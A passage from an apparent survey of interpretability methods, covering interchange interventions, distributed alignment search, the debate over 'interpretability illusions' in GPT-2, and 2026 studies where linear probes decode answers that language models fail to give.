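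Better tests specify the right outcome in advance. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) uses probes to replace a cube-solving network's representation of the current cube with that of another cube. The intervention succeeds only if the network's next move is good for the substituted cube. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a stricter test for world models. An edit must start the intended trajectory and have a different effect from random edits and edits aimed at the wrong target.

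In LeWM, such a test would show whether the predictor uses a variable. The predictor is a learned network, so it could depend heavily on a direction that contributes little to the planner's distance.

### Swapping part of a state

A third intervention uses values that the network produced itself. The researcher runs it on a *source* input and a *base* input, copies part of the source state into the base run, and checks whether the output changes as it should. With $h_b$ and $h_s$ for the two states and the columns of $U$ for perpendicular unit vectors spanning the chosen subspace, the new state is

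$$h_b + UU^\top(h_s - h_b).$$

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns $U$ by gradient descent, so that the swap produces the output the researcher expects.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) object in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a search can succeed through a pathway the network never normally uses. Their simplest example has three hidden units. An input $x$ produces the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals $x$, and only the third unit transmits the input. The first unit is *disconnected*, because it varies with the input but never affects the output. The second is *dormant*, because it would affect the output if it were nonzero but is always zero.

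The table shows what happens when we swap along each of three perpendicular directions, with a base input of 1 and a source input of 5.

| Direction swapped | New hidden state | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | +4 |
| First plus second unit | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | +4 |
| First minus second unit | (3, −2, 1) | −3 | −4 |

The second swap works perfectly, even though the second unit never varies in a normal run. The first unit's value differs between the two inputs, and the swap carries half of that difference into the second unit, which passes it on.

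Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model has to finish a sentence in which two people, say Mary and John, visit a shop and John then hands something to the other person, so the right completion is "Mary". Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for the order of the two names inside a single feed-forward block (an MLP) and another in the *residual stream*, the running sum to which every block adds its output. The table shows how much each swap reduced the log-odds lead of the correct name, where 100% means the lead is gone.

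| What they swapped | Reduction in lead | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP state | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

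The MLP's hidden state has 3,072 numbers and its output only 768, so at least three-quarters of the hidden dimensions are disconnected, meaning that changes along them don't affect the output. Removing the disconnected part of the MLP direction removed most of its effect, but the same step hardly weakened the residual-stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues accept as a faithful representation.

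Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that real inputs produce variation in directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful representation will usually have a disconnected part too. They apply the test to the toy network's third unit, which everyone agrees is real. Removing the unit's disconnected part changes the output of the swap from 5 to 1.8, so the test would reject the unit.

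We get 1.8 only if we leave the remaining direction at its shortened length. If we rescale it to length one, as Makelov and colleagues' swapping formula requires, the output is 5 again and the third unit passes. But the suspicious direction then passes too, because its connected part lies along the same line. In this toy network, the test can't separate the two directions with or without rescaling.

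The two sides disagree less about the GPT-2 results than about how to interpret them. Wu and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream that flipped about 70% of predictions and one in the MLP that flipped only 4%. They interpret the 4% as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that three components with the MLP direction's effect on the log-odds would be enough to change the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, because it trained a separate direction on each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair.

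*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers a check that avoids the word "illusion". Swapping the whole state involves no learning, so its effect comes from the network alone. The paper proves that, for small changes, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of the state add up to the effect of swapping the whole. In the toy network the sum is exact (4 + 4 − 4 = 4). A learned part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. In GPT-2's MLP, swapping the learned direction moved the lead by 46.7%, while swapping the whole state moved it by −8%. If the approximation holds, the other directions must have pushed the lead back by about 55 points.

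Such excesses are common. In a small language model given film reviews, DAS found a direction in the last state before the output. Intervening on that direction changed the answer three times as much as replacing the entire input. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the input, instead of rewarding larger effects. A strong effect from a learned direction may therefore reflect the training objective more than the network. The TwoRoom result is less vulnerable to this problem because the probe was fitted to positions, not to planning success.

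### Language models that answer worse than a probe

Several studies from 2026 report that a probe recovers the right answer from a language model that gives the wrong one. Their evidence for this gap is more conclusive than the results of their interventions.

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) tested eight models on 80 yes-or-no questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. They fitted a linear probe on ordinary causal questions and applied it unchanged to these 80. Across the eight models, the probe recovered the answer that followed from the premises at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own answers were right 35.0–52.5% of the time.

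They then tested one model, Qwen2.5-7B, in three ways. First, they compared 30 prompts with versions that reversed cause and effect, and found the main direction along which each pair's internal states differed. Erasing it removed 96.3% of the difference between the model's outputs for the two versions, while erasing a random direction had almost no effect. This is weaker evidence of use than it looks, because the direction was chosen for the difference between the paired states, so removing it should make the outputs more alike whatever it encodes. LEACE, which erases what a linear probe can read about the answer, removed only 21.6% of the difference.

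Pushing along the same direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Replacing the whole state with one from a matched ordinary question corrected 57.1% of 42 wrong answers. That swap was at layer 27 of a 28-layer model, where the state nearly determines the next word, so it may just have copied the other question's answer. Ding and Zhang conclude that the model uses the direction but that the direction alone doesn't control the answer. Their experiments don't establish that the model ignores the information the probe recovers.

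In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) gave eight models text descriptions of engineering sketches and asked how two parts were related, for example parallel or tangent. A perfect score was 1 and chance was about 0.125. Linear probes scored 0.683–0.725, while the models' answers scored 0.028–0.344. A conventional classifier working directly from the sketch's numbers reached about 0.70, so the probes could have scored this well even if the models had not worked out the relations.

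In their swapping experiment, Liang and colleagues corrupted the input and then restored clean internal states, but they measured whether the *probe's* prediction recovered, which leaves open whether the models use the information. Steering the answers was unreliable. Fine-tuning three models on 400 labelled pairs improved their answers substantially, which suggests that information a model fails to express can become usable when its weights change. Liang and colleagues claim only that the gap can be reduced.

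*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the language model Minerva-7B, comes closest to confirming that a network does not use information a probe can recover. A linear probe distinguished true from false premises with 77% accuracy, but removing the probe's direction changed the model's output in only three cases, no more than removing an unrelated direction did. A direction found with the model's Jacobian, which measures how small internal changes affect the output, worked better as an intervention. This is evidence that the model does not use the probe's direction, but other directions could still carry the same information to the output.

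A failed intervention is informative only if the method can work. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) sets a validity check for its steering method before looking at the outcome. The method failed the check, so the paper draws no causal conclusion in either direction.

The gaps can still help locate a fault. In *RepProbe* (2026), a probe counted repeated actions in synthetic videos to within one of the correct number in 92.3% and 93.9% of cases with few repetitions, while the two models' answers were that close in only 53.8% and 58.4%. The paper points out that a model's output layer is itself a linear map of the same state, so the probe has no extra capacity. But the probe's weights were fitted to the count, while the output layer's were fitted to predicting words. Once training ends, the output layer is also a fixed function of the state, and it can fail to use a variable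 that another linear map recovers easily.

### Decoding and use in the brain

Neuroscientists have had the same argument about recordings of brain activity. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019), among others, object to inferring what the brain represents from what a classifier can decode, and Lampinen and colleagues cite them to support the point that such inferences can be logically invalid. One practical answer is to count a pattern of activity as a representation only if researchers can reliably decode the content from it and changing the pattern changes behaviour in the expected way. Lampinen and colleagues add that many analyses treat variance as a sign of importance. If brains also represent simple features more strongly, a model could explain most of the variance in a recording and still miss the more complex computations.
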